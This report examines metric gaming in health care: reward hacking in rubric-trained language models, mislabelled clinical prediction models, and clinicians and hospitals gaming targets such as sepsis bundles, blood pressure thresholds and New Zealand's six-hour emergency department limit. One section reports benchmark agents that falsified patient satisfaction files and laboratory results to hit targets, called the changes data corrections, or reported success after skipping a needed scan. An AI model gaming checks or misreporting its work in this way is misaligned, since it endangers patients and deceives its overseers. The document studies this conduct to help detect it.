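|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
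| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Regrouped, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Regrouped plus a criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Regrouping recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points. Having the verifier give one overall mark for the whole checklist worked just as well, so strict all-or-nothing groups aren't essential. It seems to be enough that no criterion earns points on its own.

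Regrouping the rubric is only a partial remedy because the group scores are still added together. A model can make up for failing one group by meeting another, and extra material still raises the score, which is why the answers remain three times as long as the original model's. The team also tried a standard safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the original model. At its strongest setting, the penalty kept appropriateness at 53.6 under the regrouped rubric, but it did so mostly by stopping the model from learning, and coverage reached only 28.4.

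The harm also depends on the subject. Under the same weighted sum, appropriateness fell less in science and everyday dialogue than in medicine, and it rose 16 points in creative and practical writing. The team doesn't know why it rose.

### Wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal a few months earlier and explained it differently. It distinguishes verifier failures, in which the verifier gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, from rubric-design failures, in which the verifier applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters.

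To measure verifier failure, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model twice on the same medical questions, once with a cheap, weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies, which took no part in the training, served as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the verifier had credited since the last check were rejected by all three panel models. That share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak verifier, while it stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

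The measure can rise even if the model exploits the verifier no more than before, because it covers only newly credited criteria, and errors make up more of these when real improvement slows. But other results point to real deterioration. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept its gain.

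Larger models had the same problem. With the weak verifier, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39%, and the share of rejected credits rose by about 25 percentage points. Both models are still modest in size. Mahmoud's team had the resources for only one training run per set-up, so chance differences between runs may explain some of the detail.

The verifiers made three kinds of error, in roughly equal numbers. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of two required warnings, answers that only implied what the criterion required, and answers that addressed the right general topic without making the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

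Mahmoud's team also looked for a way to detect the problem without hiring a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. In every run this measure peaked at about the same time as the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The training reward couldn't be used this way because, with the weak verifier, it kept rising to the end.

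The second fault appeared even with the strong verifier. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness and almost one point lower for factual correctness.

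The rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something harmful was absent. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead, which is almost impossible. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rewrite the rubrics and train again, so this evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge.

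*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss to how the criteria are added up, while Mahmoud's team attributes it to what the criteria leave out. The table supports both explanations. Regrouping the existing criteria recovered 10.8 points, and adding a criterion for appropriateness to the weighted sum recovered 8.2. Doing both recovered 17.1, close to the combined 19.0, as one would expect if the two faults were separate. However, the added criterion closely resembles the physicians' standard, so some of its gain probably comes from training the model on something close to the measure used to judge it. The two changes together still left 11 points unrecovered.

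### What carries over to a hospital

These scores are grades for written answers to test questions, not hospital indicators. A model could double its rubric score without changing a hospital's mortality ratio or readmission rate. Neither study examined a model in use at a hospital or measured patient outcomes.

The mechanism carries over to any model trained this way. If a hospital used one to reply to patients' messages, urgent advice could appear far down a long reply. The hospital might also use one to draft clinical notes. If the rubric rewarded the model for each condition it named, the drafts could list more conditions than the patients had, and expected deaths would rise much as they did in route (c). Nobody at the hospital would have chosen this, and the cause would be a training score the hospital had never seen.

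The two studies found the problem by grading each model before and after training, on criteria not used in training and with judges that had not served as verifiers. A buyer can ask a supplier for the same kind of evidence, because a rising score on the supplier's own training rubric shows that the model got better at meeting the rubric, but not that its answers improved.

### A label that was wrong from the start

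Reward hacking grows during training, but a wrong label is a different fault that exists before training begins because the label doesn't match the goal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known medical case. Health systems used a commercial program to identify patients with complex needs for extra help. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated high cost as a sign of serious illness. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

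That program's bias did not depend on a loophole, because even a perfect forecast of cost would have contained the same bias. Further training would only have made the program better at predicting the wrong thing. The remedy is to change the label, for example to a direct measure of illness. With reward hacking, by contrast, stopping the training earlier can help.

In route (a), retraining the sepsis model on physicians' labels can show that the 250 extra cases came from the original labels, but not whether those labels were simply wrong or the model had learned to exploit a weakness in them. To find out, a developer can have physicians review the labels before training and then grade the model at several points during it. Wrong labels differ from the physicians' judgments at the first comparison, whereas exploitation appears later as a growing gap between the training score and the physicians'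 grades.

Sepsis models have also been trained on misleading data. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the first version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to American hospitals. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan's hospital, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

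The team measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.87 using every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 using only predictions from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47 using only those from before the first relevant order. The model seemed accurate largely because its scores reflected what the doctors had already concluded. At the alert setting in use, it flagged only one in five cases before clinicians had acted.

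Some of the drop occurred because records contain less information early in a stay. The score of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's score fell further, which suggests that its use of orders explains part of the decline. A high score that gives doctors no new information fits the definition of reward hacking, but Kamran and colleagues studied a finished model and couldn't see whether its reliance on orders had grown during training. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence of benefits for patients.

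Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Counting only predictions made before clinicians acted, the model scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and in the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted. The worst fault of the first version has therefore largely gone, but the model still raises many false alarms. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

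The scoring method can still make the new model look better than it is. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.86 when they counted each hospital stay once, by its highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Staff receive the predictions one at a time, so the lower figure may be closer to their experience.

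Doctors' decisions also remain part of the training data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the second version still uses medication and procedures as inputs. The model's label comes from Sepsis-3, the current international definition, which researchers usually apply to records by looking for a culture, antibiotics and signs of organ failure. A patient whom no doctor suspected of infection may never count as a case. An alert that prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics can help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility, though sepsis rates at their four sites did not rise after the new version arrived.

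The label may also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7 hours before the onset that Sepsis-3 assigned. A model could predict that onset perfectly and still warn doctors after they would have wanted to begin treatment. The label is wrong in the same sense as cost was in the Obermeyer team's study, and a stronger verifier or a shorter training run wouldn't correct it.

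### An agent that receives the indicator as an instruction

An organisation can also put its indicator directly into a model's instructions. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, using actions such as running commands and editing files. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 simulated workplaces, 19 of them in health care or drug research, to see what agents do when they can't honestly reach a target. Each workplace gives the agent a job, rules, a set of files and a performance target, and the checks on its work contain deliberate loopholes. A later revision of the benchmark tested twelve models from 2025 and 2026 on two wordings of every task.

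In one scenario, the agent monitors patient safety at a hospital whose leaders require a safety score of at least 98 to avoid an external audit. Agents broke the rules to meet the target in 9 of 24 runs. In a scenario with a patient satisfaction target, they did so in 15 of 24. One agent rewrote the patient file several times, raising the lowest satisfaction scores from 80–84 to 90–93, until the average met the target. In another scenario, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial needed 50 eligible patients and found 30. It changed the laboratory results of the other 25 people in the database and described this as correcting data errors. Misconduct was rare in other health scenarios, including one on quality assessment, where it occurred in 1 of 23 runs.

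These are synthetic tests, and AI judges decided what counted as a violation, with no human check, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a real hospital's agent would falsify records. The tests do show that current agents can produce the kind of false entry people usually mean by gaming.

The agent was gaming the metric by the definition used for the sepsis hospital, but it wasn't exploiting a training proxy. Nobody had trained these models on the hospital's safety score or its satisfaction target. They first saw each number in their instructions, and their weights stayed the same throughout. The agent adapted within a single session by reading a result, changing a file and checking again. The organisation writes the instructions, so it can address the gaming there. Deleting a target takes a minute, whereas a model that has learned to exploit its verifier needs new training.

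Li's team didn't run the scenarios without a target, so nobody knows how much of the misconduct would have disappeared without one. They did compare two wordings, one that ordered the agent to make sure of the result and one that only described it as desirable or important. Of 473 pairs of runs, 109 ended in violations under both wordings, 50 only under the order and 30 only under the softer version. The softer wording therefore reduced the number of runs with violations only from 159 to 139.

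Training still matters here in a more general way. Under identical instructions, the share of runs with violations ranged from none for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Ignorance of the rules explains little of this difference. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to grade records of their own runs, seven of the eleven that had broken rules judged at least 82% of their violations unethical.

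In one scenario, the agent had a patient with severe abdominal pain, nausea and fever, and a target of spending no more than $500 on tests. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model chose $450 of laboratory tests, left out the abdominal scan as too expensive and reported success. Under the same instructions, a larger Qwen model ordered the scan and accepted that it had missed the target.

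## Clinicians who adapt to the targets they are shown

A doctor or nurse who sees a target on a ward screen can act on it as directly as an AI agent that reads one in its instructions. In route (b), a screen showing each team's sepsis score led clinicians to write "sepsis" in 250 more charts. Staff can also respond to a target in other ways, some of which the display is meant to encourage.

### Five responses to one display

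If the screen shows the share of septic patients who got antibiotics within three hours, as SEP-1 requires, staff could raise that share by checking the patients most likely to have sepsis more often and treating them sooner. They could make time for this by doing less of the work the screen doesn't measure, such as relieving pain or talking to families. They could prioritize patients by the deadline, treating one at two hours and fifty minutes before a sicker one who has just arrived, and leaving patients already past three hours until last. They could change the record, for instance by waiting to write "sepsis" if that word starts the clock. They could also keep difficult patients out of the count by transferring them or recording a reason for an exemption.

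Hiding the team's score while keeping the alerts on would affect each response differently.

| Response | Likely effect of hiding the score | Gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| More effort on the right patients | Score and care both fall back | No, this is what the display is for |
| Effort taken from unmeasured work | Sepsis care falls back, other care recovers | Only if the score stands for the whole ward |
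| Action timed to the threshold | Score falls, the sickest wait less | Yes, in part |
| Changed recording | Score falls, care stays the same | Yes, unless the new entries are more accurate |
| Avoiding patients who spoil the score | Score falls, those patients get ordinary care | Yes, unless the reason is clinical |

Gaming is hardest to identify when staff raise a sepsis score by taking effort from other work. The score still measures sepsis care accurately, which is why Kelman and Friedman distinguish effort substitution from gaming. But a board may treat the score as a measure of the whole ward's quality, and it has risen more than overall care has improved. Working to a deadline is also a mixed case, because some patients do get their drugs earlier, and only the part of the gain that doesn't benefit patients is gaming.

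### One measured task among several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why a reward for one task can damage another. Their main example was the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides attention between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. The worker is content to do a normal amount of work for fixed pay and doesn't mind how to divide it. Pay is

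pay = a × measured score + b

where a is the reward rate and b is the fixed part.

Suppose a nurse has a free hour and spends m minutes on timed sepsis checks, which the screen counts, and the other 60 − m minutes watching and talking to patients, which it doesn't. Both matter, so suppose the benefit to patients is m × (60 − m), which is zero if the nurse neglects either. On fixed pay, the nurse follows the ward's instruction to split the hour evenly, and the benefit is 30 × 30 = 900. Any reward for checks, however small, makes it worth spending all 60 minutes on them, which doubles the score and reduces the benefit to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in a case like this contains no reward at all.

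Most nurses care about their patients, which makes the result less severe. Suppose the nurse values the benefit to patients as well as a reward worth 20 per minute of checks, and so maximises m(60 − m) + 20m. The best choice is m = 40. The score rises by a third and the benefit falls from 900 to 800, even though the nurse records nothing false. But if the ward had been doing only 10 minutes of checks an hour, the same move to 40 would raise the benefit from 500 to 800, so a target does most good when the measured task had been neglected.

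Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a general formula. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best reward rate is

a = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder it gets to do more of one task as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The reward should be smaller if the tasks compete for time (C₁₂ is positive) and larger if doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

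British family doctors offer some evidence on which of these holds in medicine. Since 2004 the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) has paid general practices according to the share of eligible patients who get, for example, a yearly asthma review. *Socioeconomic inequalities in the quality of care for long-term conditions in England* explains that the payment starts at a lower threshold and stops growing at an upper one. In *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching*, Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández (2025) used the upper threshold to find a comparison group when the scheme reduced its rewards for several tasks in 2011. Practices at the upper threshold for a task whose rewards hadn't changed had little reason to alter their work on it, so they could be compared with practices below the threshold.

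The study could test 25 tasks. On five of them, practices below the threshold let their performance slip when the rewards for other work fell. Work on one task therefore helped with others, perhaps because a patient who comes in for one check can have another in the same visit. The study found no tasks that competed. But all the tasks tested were rewarded, and by 2011 practices had spent years hiring nurses to do them. Hiring gave the practices more staff time, whereas the time a ward nurse has in an hour is fixed.

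*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies. On 19 indicators that the programme did not reward, quality matched the level predicted by earlier trends after one year but was 1.9 percentage points below it after three. The model predicts this kind of shortfall for competing tasks, though the effect is small and all 19 indicators come from a single paper.

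### A hospital that took time targets off the screen

The emergency department at Klinikum Wolfsburg, in Germany, came close to running the link-cutting test when it changed its software. Nurses there sort arrivals with the Manchester Triage System, which uses flowcharts to put each patient in one of five colour-coded groups. Under the German version, a doctor should see a red patient at once, an orange one within 10 minutes, a yellow one within 30, a green one within 90 and a blue one within 120. The old software showed staff these targets, while the new version listed patients in order of urgency instead.

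Bienzeisler, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Displaying the Time Targets of the Manchester Triage System*, compared all of 2014 with October 2015 to January 2016. Based on Goodhart's law, they expected that the displayed targets had been distorting the order in which doctors saw patients.

| | Targets shown | Targets removed |
|---|---|---|
| Visits analysed | 34,727 | 10,459 |
| Median wait for a doctor after triage | 39 min | 41 min |
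| – orange patients | 12 min | 10 min |
| – yellow patients | 26 min | 24 min |
| – green patients | 46 min | 50 min |
| – blue patients | 41 min | 67 min |
| Triaged patients seen late | 27.6% | 31.4% |
| Visits triaged as orange | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Visits that went straight to a doctor | 46.8% | 24.6% |
| Median number of patients in the department | 12 | 15 |

The department did worse against its own targets, but the patients who waited longer were the least urgent ones. This is roughly what we would expect after the limits disappeared if doctors had been picking out green and blue patients who were close to their limits.

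The improvement for orange patients is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract puts their waits at 0.49 times the earlier level, but that figure is one term in a statistical model and has to be multiplied by a general increase of 1.27, which gives about 0.62. The raw median wait fell by only two minutes.

A change in who went through triage could by itself lower the median wait for orange patients. In 2014 nearly half of all visitors went straight to a doctor, so they had no triage colour and no wait in the table. Afterwards only a quarter did. If some patients who would previously have skipped triage now got an orange label, and a doctor still saw them almost immediately, the orange median would fall although nobody was treated sooner. The share of visits labelled orange did triple, which Bienzeisler and colleagues suggest came from the switch from paper flowcharts to electronic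 ones, since more formal triage tends to rate patients as more urgent.

The later period covered only autumn and winter, and the department was more crowded then, which may account for some of the longer waits. The new screen still raised a red flag when a patient passed the limit, so it only partly removed the link. The clock stopped when a doctor opened the patient's record, which may have been before the doctor reached the patient. One of the listed affiliations is Dedalus, which supplied the software. Without a comparison hospital, the study can't establish that time targets pull doctors away from sicker patients, though it makes this plausible.

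### Readings just inside the target

When people respond to a threshold, results tend to pile up on the side that counts as good, which economists call bunching. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández found it in practices' scores for 25 of the 41 QOF tasks whose payment rules stayed the same. It was clear for yearly reviews of patients with COPD and absent for thyroid tests. The scores bunched at the upper threshold, above which practices earn nothing more, so a practice could land there honestly by doing the amount of work it was paid for. UCLPartners (2024), a London health partnership, says that practices work particularly hard on QOF towards the end of the financial year.

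Blood pressure leaves much more room for choice, because it changes from minute to minute. The usual target is a reading below 140/90, where the first number is the systolic pressure, at the heartbeat, and the second is the diastolic, between beats. How a scheme counts readings can matter as much as the treatment. Under the QOF, according to *Inequities in hypertension management*, a patient with no reading in the past 12 months counts as uncontrolled, so a practice can raise its score by measuring people before it treats anyone. The American version counts the lowest systolic and lowest diastolic results when a clinician records several, according to the software company Elation Health's instructions to its customers. A patient with readings of 142/88 and 138/92 therefore passes with a combined 138/88, even though both readings missed the target.

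Kottke, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program*, studied 11 American clinics that replaced their hand-operated cuffs with automatic monitors. The share of readings below 140/90 fell from 84.3% to 69.9%. Part of that drop occurred because staff repeated more high readings and recorded both results. The last reading of each visit is therefore a fairer comparison, and the share of those below 140/90 fell from 86.9% to 81.5%. Across the clinics' parent organisation, the published rate of controlled blood pressure dropped from over 80% to 73.5% in two years. The old readings had been too low, and the patients had probably not got sicker. Diagnoses of high blood pressure rose over the next three years.

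Low readings needn't come from a wish to meet the target. Under the old method, a third of readings ended in zero, where a fifth would be expected, even though rounding to 140 fails the target. The excess of 138s does look like a response to the threshold. It persisted with the automatic monitors in place, especially in the last reading for patients already diagnosed. A monitor should produce 138 about as often as 137 or 139, so staff were presumably still choosing some of the numbers.

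Even so, bunching of recorded values just below a threshold can reflect good judgement. *Discretion in Clinical Decision Making* (Boone, 2025) studied 619,907 patients at 257 public clinics in Chile, where doctors and nurses had no financial reason to avoid diagnosing high blood pressure. At about a tenth of the clinics, between 6% and 62% of the patients whose systolic pressure should have been just above 140 had a recorded figure just below it. Staff may have repeated the test, averaged several results or simply written down a different number.

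These patients later had fewer strokes and heart attacks, whereas they should have had more if the staff had been hiding real disease. The staff were apparently lowering the readings of patients they believed to be healthy, and were less willing to do so for men and for patients over 65, two groups at higher risk. A hospital that finds a pile-up of readings at 138 therefore still has to find out what happened to the patients.

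Ho and colleagues' review offers something like a national test of cutting the link between recorded quality and payment, because the QOF stopped paying for many tasks in 2014 and Scotland abandoned the scheme in 2016. In the first year of payment, recorded quality rose a median of 6.1 points above its earlier trend, but after three years the gain was only 0.7. Three years after payment ended, recorded quality was 12.8 points below trend. It fell by 46.1 points for complex tasks, such as foot screening for diabetic patients, and by 2.8 for treatments, such as flu vaccination. A vaccination or prescription leaves other evidence, but a foot check is counted only if somebody writes it down, so some of the larger fall may be missing paperwork. The review can't separate changes in recording from changes in care. It also can't separate staff from institution, since British family doctors typically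 own the practices that receive the money.

### Patients left out of the count

The QOF also let doctors exclude patients from the calculation. Roland's *Should doctors be able to exclude patients from pay-for-performance schemes?* reports that a quarter of family doctors' pay initially depended on the scheme. This gave them a strong motive to exclude patients who would miss the targets. It also gave them a good reason to want exclusions, because without them a doctor would lose money for recognising that a dying patient doesn't need a cholesterol target.

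If practices had used exclusions to reach the upper threshold, those just above it should have excluded more patients than those just below. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández found this pattern for only three of 40 indicators, and they cite an official study that found no gaming. This is fairly good evidence against widespread abuse around the threshold, but the comparison wouldn't detect a practice that excluded too many patients on every indicator, whatever its score.

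### Dashboards that change little

Staff can't game a score they ignore, and some clinicians rarely look at theirs. Twohig, Rivington and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician dashboard views and improvement in preventative health outcome measures*, counted how often 120 American primary care clinicians opened a dashboard of their own results over five months. Half opened it no more than twice, and 31 never did. The number of views had almost no correlation with changes in cancer screening (0.06) or diabetes control (−0.05). Screening still rose from 54.4% to 58.8%, so a hospital that looked only at the average might have credited the dashboard.

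Other results are more favourable. *Impact of visualising healthcare quality performance* (Yang, Alveyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies, ten of which reported a significant change on at least one measure. Only two were randomised trials. In one of these, doctors given a dashboard prescribed antibiotics for infections that warranted them about as often as doctors without it (65% against 64%). Doctors who used the dashboard prescribed fewer antibiotics for respiratory infections overall, but those who choose to look at their results may be more careful to begin with.

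In *Association of Qualified Clinical Data Registry Clinician Dashboard Engagement With Performance*, Kersey, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 211 American rheumatology practices and found that performance rose with dashboard use on four of eight measures. The link was strongest for regular assessment of how active a patient's arthritis was, which a practice can improve by examining more patients or by recording examinations it already does. Kersey and colleagues also can't tell whether the dashboard helped or whether good practices use dashboards more. None of the 12 studies in Yang's review looked at how clinicians used the information, so these studies are poor evidence of gaming and only moderate evidence of better care.

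### Sepsis alerts and bundles

A bundle is a set of steps that staff should complete together, like those in SEP-1. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, linked alerts to better adherence on every element of the bundle, and electronic alerts to 22% lower mortality. However, nine of the studies it combined started the clock when the patient arrived, six at triage, and one when staff recognised the sepsis. If the clock starts at recognition, a team that recognises sepsis late can still appear to treat it quickly.

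Some efforts to raise compliance work mainly through paperwork. Nassem (2025), in *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures*, describes a community hospital that wanted to raise its SEP-1 compliance from 57% to at least 69%. Neither a template and standard set of orders in the electronic record nor monthly education sheets for junior doctors achieved this. The hospital then made a paper sepsis sheet compulsory. Such a sheet can raise compliance by reminding a doctor to repeat a blood test, or only by supplying a missing entry for care that was already adequate.

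Higher compliance may also be a weak indicator of survival. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (2025) examined 590 patients. Those whose care met the standard seemed more likely to survive, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how complicated each case was. Patients whose care failed the standard were older, had more illnesses and more often arrived confused or without a fever, which made their sepsis harder to recognise. Doctors who treat such patients will tend to score badly.

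The other worry is that staff will give antibiotics to anyone who might count as a sepsis case, and there is room for such overuse. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* covers 6.3 million adults admitted to American hospitals from 2017 to 2021. Suspected sepsis accounted for half the use of two important groups of broad-spectrum drugs, but laboratories found resistant bacteria in only 9.5% of the cases treated with such drugs. Doctors have to choose a drug before those results arrive, so the figure doesn't show how many prescriptions were mistakes. It also doesn't show that SEP-1 caused them.

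There is little direct evidence of harm. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, a 2026 review, found only three papers on the side effects of sepsis protocols. In one, the odds that any emergency patient would get antibiotics rose by 8%, with no increase in complications. In another, the rate of multidrug-resistant organisms found by laboratories rose from 0.35% to 0.72%. The third found no change in resistant infections.

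More treatment can also mean better-directed treatment. *Sepsis in the emergency department* (2025) reports on a programme that taught sepsis care and careful antibiotic use together. Staff took blood cultures from 42.4% of patients, up from 20.5%, and gave antibiotics to 46.8%, up from 25.7%. The share of cultures that came back negative stayed at about 45%, but it should have risen if staff had been testing indiscriminately to complete the bundle. Adherence to the hospital's antibiotic guidelines also doubled. This was a before-and-after comparison, but the results look much more like extra effort on the right patients than like gaming.

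Very little of this evidence involves displays driven by AI. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes models meant to raise compliance by recognising sepsis earlier, including one that screens every inpatient at a 255-bed hospital using six clinical variables. Lower mortality at such a hospital wouldn't show whether staff had also changed what they recorded. Lausanne's model-fed ward dashboards are more relevant, but the programme had no comparison wards similar enough to isolate the dashboards' effect. A prediction can also become a target, as when managers hold a ward to a predicted length of stay.

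### The view from the clinic

Clinicians sometimes have good reason to distrust a metric. ACP Internist's *Hypertension performance measure 'flawed'* (2022) reports the American College of Physicians' objections to the blood pressure target. The college's own guideline recommends a systolic pressure below 150 for most people over 60, and below 140 only for those with a history of stroke or a high risk of heart disease. A doctor who leaves a frail patient at 146 may therefore be following the guideline but failing the metric. Adding another drug would improve the score but might cause a fall. The doctor could instead repeat the test until it shows 138, which is gaming, but is better for this patient than honest compliance because it avoids the extra drug.

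Staff are also short of time. The clinics in Kottke's study told nurses to let a patient with a high reading rest for five minutes and measure again, but Boone describes busy clinics where staff have only a few minutes for the whole visit. Bienzeisler and colleagues cite research suggesting that on-screen prompts add to doctors' mental load and that time pressure can make their decisions worse. *Do pay-for-performance schemes improve quality in community pharmacy?* reports complaints from health professionals that a narrow focus on targets erodes their autonomy.

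Fear of sanction is harder to document, since people who alter a record to protect themselves have little reason to tell a researcher. It can deter false reporting as well as encourage it. British family doctors stood to lose income if they missed their QOF targets, but health service inspectors could visit a practice they suspected of false reporting. Twohig and colleagues concede that their dashboard fell short of the timely, non-punitive feedback that earlier research recommends.

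The doctors at Wolfsburg were delighted with the screen that no longer showed time targets. They refused to go back to the old one for further research, so nobody could check whether the effect would reverse.

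## Organisations that redesign work around the measured outcome

A hospital can take its targets off the screen, as Wolfsburg did, and still raise its scores if managers rearrange the work. They can open a unit where waiting time doesn't count towards the target, change the rules for admitting patients, hire people to complete the records, or buy software that finds entries to delete from a waiting list. Such an arrangement is institutional gaming when it improves the score more than it improves care, and continues to do so even if no clinician thinks about the metric. The coding review in route (c) would be an example if the hospital had bought it to improve the ratio.

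Most genuine improvements are also redesigns. A hospital that keeps antibiotics in the emergency department, so that nurses don't have to wait for the pharmacy, treats sepsis faster whether or not anyone measures the time to treatment. To tell such a redesign from gaming, a board usually has to follow patients beyond the point where measurement ends.

### Short-stay units

A short-stay unit is a small ward, often attached to the emergency department, for patients who need some hours of observation but may not need a full admission. Where a target limits time in the emergency department, moving a patient to the unit usually ends the time counted towards the target.

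Under a six-hour target, a patient moved to another unit in time counts as a success, whatever the reason for the move. A patient with chest pain may have a normal first blood test and need a second one some hours later, and is better off waiting in a bed in a quiet unit than on a trolley in a crowded department. At a hospital in New Zealand, another patient arrives at ten at night and needs a surgeon's opinion, but no surgical registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) works overnight. Shortly before four in the morning, staff move this patient to an assessment unit to wait for the day shift.

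To judge whether a short-stay unit is gaming or improvement, one has to know which patients go there and when. Transfers for clinical reasons should happen at every stage of a visit, while transfers made to meet the target should cluster just before the time limit. A board can check whether patients got through the hospital any faster by measuring the total time from arrival to a decision, including time in both the emergency department and the unit. Even a transfer made only to meet the target may help someone, because it frees a space for the next person in the waiting room.

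### New Zealand's six-hour target

In 2009 New Zealand's government set a target for 95% of patients to leave the emergency department within six hours, whether they went home, to a ward or to another hospital. The country's 20 district health boards reported their results every quarter, and the health ministry publicised them in local newspapers. New Zealand relied on this publicity and on the minister informally pressing chief executives, whereas England had backed its earlier target with ratings and financial penalties.

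Tenbensel and colleagues studied four hospitals that handled more than a quarter of the country's emergency visits. They collected recorded lengths of stay from 2007 to 2012, so they could compare the years before and after the target. They also used 68 interviews with clinicians and managers, 47 in early 2011 and 21 in mid-2012. The interviewer never asked about gaming, so staff volunteered every account of it. The team later searched the transcripts for words such as "fudging" and "clock-stopping".

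One statistical sign of gaming was an excess of times ending in zero. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% should have a time of exactly 360, the last minute that meets the target. At Hospital 2 the share peaked at 24%. People also round numbers for innocent reasons, but the excess appeared only after the target was introduced. It began earlier at Hospital 2, which had set its own six-hour target in 2008.

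Another sign was a spike in the number of stays ending just before the limit. The team calculated its height as

spike = a − (b + c) / 2

where a is the percentage of admitted patients who stayed 346 to 360 minutes, b is the percentage who stayed 331 to 345 minutes, and c is the percentage who stayed 361 to 375. If a is 9, b is 4 and c is 2, the spike is 6 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than the zeros, because a deadline can also prompt staff to finish real work. The spike alone doesn't reveal whether patients had reached a ward, gone to a short-stay unit or only disappeared from the computer.

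The remaining sign, a recorded stay of 15 minutes or less, appeared only at Hospital 4. The hospital sent patients referred by their family doctors straight to its short-stay unit, which is legitimate medicine, but counted them as emergency visits that had met the target. By 2012 these stays made up 24% of its visits.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within six hours, April–June 2009 | 80.7% | 78.7% | 62.6% | 55.5% |
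| Within six hours, October–December 2012 | 94.9% | 96.2% | 84.8% | 97.8% |
| Spending on the target per visit (NZ$) | 6.44 | 15.14 | 17.42 | 32.32 |
| Excess of times ending in zero, 2011–12 | Very high | Moderate | Moderate | Very high |
| Spike before the limit, 2012 (points) | Over 8 | About 4 | About 4 | About 4 |
| Stays of 0–15 minutes, 2012 | No excess | No excess | No excess | 24% |

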